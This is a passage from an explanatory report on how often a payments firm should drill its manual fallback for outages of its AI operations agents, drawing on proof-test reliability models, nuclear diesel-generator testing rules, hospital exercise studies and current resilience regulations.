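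The manager who approves the drill may be the one who cut the on-call team because the AI agents were doing so well. A failed drill would then be evidence against that decision. Without cheating, the manager could make a pass more likely by asking for a quiet day, a familiar fault and an experienced team, since each request would be reasonable and sound like ordinary caution.

One remedy is to let someone outside the team's management choose the fault and the date. Another is to judge the organisers by the problems they find and the team by how many of those it later fixes, so that neither gains from an easy pass. A company should also be suspicious if its teams never fail, because a pass that almost any team would achieve is weak evidence that a team could handle the real event.

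Easy drills still have defenders. Even Rouse and Parker accept that practising routine arrangements may keep skills from fading. Kerry Fosher, an emergency-preparedness researcher, told Government Executive that people learn 90% of what an exercise teaches before the day itself. Fosher's example is two agencies that compare their plans and find that each expects the other to bring the gas masks. Eric Noji worked on 82 disasters and never saw anyone use the formal plan, which is a reason to value the working relationships people build while preparing.

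This is a good reason to use easy drills for training. The 18 pilots who handled every familiar emergency correctly had presumably learned to do so from predictable practice, and an airline would be foolish to stop that practice. But passing an easy drill is still no better as evidence that a team can handle a real outage. The payments firm can use easy drills to teach new engineers where the runbooks are and whom to call, and leave the results out when it estimates how the team would do in a real outage.

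## How often should the drill be repeated, and what do rules require?

The payments firm's engineers restored card payments in 47 minutes, but that result reflects the staff, systems and agents the firm had that Tuesday, and all of these change. If each of the four engineers has a one in four chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all four are still there a year later is 0.75⁴, or 32%. Colleagues also rename log fields, suppliers add AI to tools that used to work without it, and the firm gives its agents more of the work, so the engineers who stay get less practice. After a year, the pass may no longer show whether the current team can restore payments without AI.

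Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a manual fallback deteriorates. Safety engineers have a simple model of the same problem for standby equipment, which sits idle until an emergency and can break unnoticed.

### The proof-test model

A proof test is a periodic check that standby equipment would work if needed. Suppose the firm's manual fallback breaks unnoticed r times a year on average, and the firm tests it every T years and repairs whatever it finds. The chance that the fallback is broken rises from zero just after a test to about rT just before the next one, so it averages about rT/2. A breakage stays hidden for half the interval on average.

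If a hidden breakage occurs once every five years (r = 0.2), the fallback is unavailable 2.5% of the time with quarterly tests (0.2 × 0.25 / 2) and 10% of the time with yearly tests.

The shortcut works only when rT is small. If the fallback broke once a year on average, which is plausible for software that changes every week, the exact figures would be about 12% with quarterly tests and 37% with yearly ones. A firm can estimate r by counting the new breakages that its drills find and dividing by the years between the first drill and the latest. It should leave out whatever the first drill found, because those problems may have started long before that drill.

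A firm can also use the model to choose the interval between drills. Suppose a drill costs £5,000 in staff time, the firm needs its manual fallback once every five years, and it loses £500,000 each time the fallback doesn't work when needed.

| Drills | Cost of drills per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | £5,000 | £10,000 | £15,000 |
| Twice a year | £10,000 | £5,000 | £15,000 |
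| Quarterly | £20,000 | £2,500 | £22,500 |

The cheapest interval between drills is √(2 × cost of a drill / (r × uses per year × loss)). Here that is about eight and a half months, at a total cost of roughly £14,100 a year. The total hardly changes between six months and a year, so the exact date matters little. If a failed response cost four times as much, the best interval would be half as long.

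### Faults that the drill doesn't reveal

These figures assume that a drill reveals every breakage, but no drill does. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), shows what happens when a test covers only part of the equipment. A plant has a valve that must close in an emergency, but can test it fully only every four years, when the plant shuts down. With 0.016 dangerous failures a year, the valve would fail 3.2% of the times it was needed.

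The plant can also move the valve part of the way every three months without shutting down. This reveals a valve stuck open, but not one that doesn't close completely. The partial test lowers the figure from 3.2% to 1.5%. Running it every hour would lower the figure only to 1.4%, because the remaining failures all come from parts of the valve that the partial test never checks.

Suppose the payments firm's drills reveal 60% of breakages, and the rest are found only in a larger exercise held every two years. With r = 0.2, the breakages that drills reveal contribute 0.6 × 0.2 × T / 2, and the rest contribute 0.4 × 0.2 × 2 / 2, or 8%, however often the firm drills. The total is about 9.5% with quarterly drills and 14% with yearly ones.

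| Drills | Reveal 60% of breakages | Reveal 90% | Reveal all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Twice a year | 11% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Quarterly | 9.5% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| Monthly | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0.8% |

One complete drill a year is almost as good as four partial ones. A firm that already drills quarterly gains only one percentage point by drilling monthly, but more than five by widening its drills so they reveal 90% of breakages. To widen them, it could run one at night, phone the backup contacts instead of assuming they'll answer, or start with a customer's complaint instead of an alert.

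The figures in this table also depend heavily on the two-yearly exercise. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of industrial control systems, gives the same formula but lets the faults that tests miss accumulate over the equipment's whole lifetime. If the firm skipped the same steps in every drill for five years and held no larger exercise, undetected faults in those steps alone would make the fallback unavailable for nearly a fifth of that time.

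### Where the comparison with people fails

People, unlike valves, improve with practice, so a drill can slow the loss of skill as well as reveal it. The model leaves this benefit out, which is a reason to drill somewhat more often than its results imply, particularly on diagnosis.

The model also assumes that a repair makes the equipment as good as new. The firm can replace a password that no longer works in a minute, but recording that an engineer couldn't find a fault doesn't teach the engineer how to find it. Skill also tends to fade gradually, so there may be no single day on which the team lost the ability to respond.

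The formula also assumes that breakages arrive at random, but many of the things that weaken a manual fallback happen on dates the firm knows, such as an engineer's last day or the launch of a new login system. Waiting six months for the next scheduled drill makes little sense when the firm knows that something important has changed.

A fallback can fail even when its logins and runbooks work, because engineers may not find the cause of an incident in time. Testing more often will make that less likely only if people learn from the tests.

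The formula is therefore most useful for logins, contact lists, offline copies and off switches, while for people it gives at best a rough starting interval between drills.

It also assumes that the firm tests its fallback much more often than it needs it. HSE advises that the number of real uses expected between tests should be far below one, because the aim is to find failures before an emergency happens. A firm that loses its agents every month will discover most broken logins during those outages, and its customers will have to wait while it fixes them.

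### How US nuclear regulators judge diesel generators

Nuclear power stations need electricity to cool their reactors, and most US plants have emergency diesel generators in case the grid fails. Plant operators faced the payments firm's problem decades ago, because a generator that starts today may not start next month.

In the late 1970s, reports from operating plants showed that these generators started about 94% of the time, according to *Item B-56*, a history of the issue from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The goal for new plants was 99%. In 1982 NRC staff proposed requiring operators of existing plants to improve any generator at or below 95%, and to repair and requalify any below 90%. Two failures in a generator's last 20 attempts would mean more frequent testing. The NRC later settled the matter through broader guidance on maintenance and testing, issued in 1993.

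NUMARC (1989), an industry group's guide to keeping these generators reliable, describes a way to judge a long record. After each failure, the operator counts the failures in the last 20, 50 and 100 attempts at the plant and compares each count with a trigger. The triggers are 3, 5 and 8 failures for a 95% target, and 3, 4 and 5 for a 97.5% target.

We can use the binomial distribution to estimate how well each trigger separates a good generator from a poor one, if we count a start and the run that follows it as one attempt.

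| Attempts | Trigger for a 95% target | Chance that a 95% reliable generator reaches it | Chance that a 90% reliable generator reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 failures | 8% | 32% |
| 50 | 5 failures | 10% | 57% |
| 100 | 8 failures | 13% | 79% |

Twenty attempts catch fewer than a third of the poor generators, and a hundred catch most of them. But a hundred attempts can span more than four years, so the oldest results may no longer represent the equipment. NUMARC uses all three counts because of this trade-off. Operators also check the counts repeatedly, which gives a good generator more chances to set off a false alarm than the table suggests. NUMARC therefore used computer simulations to set its triggers.

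When a generator's failures reach a trigger, the operator must review past failures, look for weaknesses in the maintenance programme and check that any improvement has worked, although reaching a trigger doesn't prove that the generator is bad. Even after a single failure that reaches no trigger, the operator must find the cause and consider whether it could disable several generators at once.

The NRC's current guide, *Application and Testing of Onsite Emergency Alternating Current Power Sources* (2021), sets a stricter standard for new designs that are neither diesels nor combustion turbines. Their makers should demonstrate at least 95% reliability with 95% confidence, which takes 59 successes without a failure. Plants can depart from the guide if they justify another method.

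Reserve generators also make emergency power much more reliable. In *System Study*, Ma (2025) modelled the emergency power systems at 93 US reactors using data from 1998 to 2024. In the model, the systems failed to supply power for a 24-hour emergency about once in 560 attempts on average. The average rate was about one in 340 at plants that effectively needed one of two generators to work, and one in 2,200 at plants that needed one of four or more.

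The payments firm can't copy this by doubling its rota, because eight engineers with the same faulty runbook will all make the same mistake. Ma left human error and recovery out of the model to study the machinery alone. So even in nuclear power, these figures don't measure whether people would respond correctly.

The payments firm would also accumulate tests much more slowly. A plant that tests two generators every month collects 100 attempts in about four years, while the firm would need 50 years at two drills a year.

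### Evidence that frequent exercises help

Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, compared hospitals during a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in the previous three years did significantly better on objective measures than those that had taken part in fewer. Hospital size, teaching status, years of experience with emergency preparedness and the number of recent training sessions staff had attended made no clear difference.

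This is encouraging, especially the contrast between exercises and ordinary training. But the study was observational, so the exercises may not have caused the better results. An energetic emergency manager, for example, might be the reason a hospital both holds more exercises and has better plans. The study also measured the outcome with a tabletop exercise, and hospitals that often do exercises may simply be better at exercises.

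Three exercises in three years is also only one a year. Agboola and colleagues provide some support for drilling yearly rather than rarely, but they don't show that quarterly drills are better.

### One record for drills, checks and real outages

With so few full drills, a company also needs to use its other evidence. The diesel programme has sensible rules for this in NUMARC's definitions. Real emergency starts count alongside tests. If an inspector finds a fault that would have stopped the generator from starting, the operator records an attempt and a failure, even though nobody tried to start it. Trial runs during a repair don't count, so an operator can't use easy successes to make up for a failure.

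The guides differ on whether to count the final test after a repair. NUMARC left it out of the record for diesels, while the NRC counts it for combustion turbines. A company can use either rule as long as it chooses before seeing the results.

The payments firm could keep a similar record, with a separate row for each part of the response. Here is an invented example covering one year.

| Part of the response | Attempts in component checks | In drills | In real outages | Failures |
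|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency login | 96 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Finding the runbook | 24 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Finding the cause in time | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole response within 60 minutes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The whole response succeeded only two times out of three, but if the firm added all the results together, it could report 135 successes in 140 attempts, or 96%. More than three-quarters of those successes are logins, which are easy to repeat and were never much in doubt.

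Each entry should also include who took part, how the agents became unavailable, whether anyone expected it, and which version of the system was running. Reviewers can then leave out results that no longer apply, such as a pass by engineers who have since left.

Real outages provide the most realistic test, but they are hard to score. If the agents come back after 20 minutes and finish the repair, the team has neither passed nor failed the 60-minute claim, so the firm should record the attempt as incomplete. It should also record outages in which engineers waited for the agents to return. Otherwise the record will contain only incidents that people felt able to handle, and the success rate will look too high.

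### Changes that should trigger a new drill

NUMARC recommends considering special tests of the changed part after an improvement to a generator. The payments firm can likewise repeat a small check after a small change and save full drills for changes that affect diagnosis or the team.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| An agent gets new permissions or takes over a new job | Whether an engineer can do that job from their own account |
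| A new login, chat, monitoring or network system | Emergency logins and the runbook's queries, on the same day |
| A supplier adds AI to a tool that the runbook relies on | That tool, with the AI blocked |
| Half the engineers from the last drill have left the rota | A full drill that includes their replacements |
| A repair after a failed drill or a real outage | The step that failed, then a similar fault with different engineers |

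The threshold of half is a judgement, and a team that depends on one expert should drill as soon as that person leaves. An upgrade to the AI model matters less by itself, since people don't use the model when the agents are off. But a better model often leads a firm to hand over more work, and engineers may have gone months without doing that work before anyone notices.

### What the rules require

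Most resilience laws predate AI agents. Many require organisations to prepare for losing their technology, but none of the rules below clearly requires a drill with AI disabled.

| Rules | Fallback | Test | Test with AI disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Required | Required at least yearly | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | People must be able to override or stop the AI | Required for the AI system, not for the manual fallback | Not specified |
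| UK operational resilience rules | Firms must keep important services within set limits | Required regularly | Not specified |
| Singapore's AI guidelines for finance | In the 2025 draft, contingency plans for high-risk AI | None in published summaries | None in published summaries |
| US hospital rules | Required | Emergency exercises twice a year | Not specified |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025, comes closest to requiring this drill. Most of these companies must test their technology continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions. They also need tested plans for leaving the outside suppliers that support those functions. The provider of a hosted AI model would probably count as such a supplier if payments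 depended on the model. But a firm could meet the yearly requirement by switching to a backup data centre with its agents still running, or by moving its agents to another model, without testing whether its engineers can search a log themselves.

The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard its output and stop it. Companies that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The Act also mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. A company could satisfy all this without having anyone who can do the work once the system is stopped. Many operations agents are also not classed as high-risk, although one that acts as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or an electricity supply could be. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European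 Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so companies should check which date now applies.

British financial regulators base their rules on services rather than technologies. A firm identifies its important business services and sets an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the maximum disruption it could tolerate. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. They must test this regularly, and also after material changes or improvements prompted by an earlier test. The payments firm's 60-minute limit would fit this framework well, and losing every AI provider on one morning is now easy to defend as a plausible scenario. But each firm chooses its own scenarios, so it may leave that one out.

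On 7 October 2026, Singapore's central bank issued guidelines specifically about AI in finance, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their risks, and cover oversight, controls over an AI system's life cycle and the use of outside suppliers' AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start date for the oversight requirements and October 2028 for the life cycle controls.

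The November 2025 draft went further than most rules on fallbacks. *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says the draft asked institutions to develop contingency plans for high-risk uses of AI. This was one of the life cycle controls, so it would take effect in 2028 if the final guidelines kept it. Xinhua's summary of the final version mentions neither contingency plans nor tests of them. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the central bank will consult the industry in 2027 on what extra guidance it needs for agentic AI. That consultation would be a good opportunity to propose drills without AI.

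US hospitals have two sets of rules. One is the security rule of HIPAA, the federal law on health information, which requires plans for backing up data, recovering from a disaster and protecting electronic records while working in emergency mode. Periodic testing of these plans is "addressable", so a hospital can adopt a reasonable alternative or document why testing isn't appropriate. In January 2025 the federal health department proposed requiring a test at least every 12 months.

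Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare or Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, must also hold two emergency exercises a year. One has to be a full-scale or functional exercise, and the other can be a tabletop. After a real emergency that forces it to activate its plan, a hospital can skip its next full-scale or functional exercise. A hospital could meet these requirements with two flood exercises and never practise reading scans without its AI.

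These rules may be better left general, because a law that names one technology dates quickly, and managers required to hold a drill without AI might choose the easiest one. But a general rule works only if organisations recognise that they could lose access to AI, and many haven't yet listed the work their agents do.

### AWS's schedule and common practice

AWS's voluntary guidance is more specific than any of these laws. AWS rates the risk of having no tested emergency runbooks as high, and recommends full drills twice a year in which people carry out the manual procedures that replace the agents. It gives no evidence for choosing that interval. In the proof-test model with r = 0.2, two complete drills a year would leave the fallback unavailable 5% of the time, or 11% if the drills revealed only 60% of breakages. The quarterly tabletops AWS also recommends probably help a little between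 full drills.

Few companies seem to do much testing with AI turned off, since LogicMonitor's 2026 survey report found that deliberate failure tests in production are uncommon in general. No survey seems to cover when companies last restored a service with every agent off.

The payments firm could reasonably check logins and runbook queries monthly, run a tabletop exercise each quarter and hold two full drills a year. One full drill could repeat a familiar kind of fault with new engineers, and the other could cover whatever earlier drills left out, such as a night shift or the loss of the chat system. If the firm operates in the EU or Britain, it can probably count these drills towards its mandatory tests, provided the scenarios meet the legal requirements.
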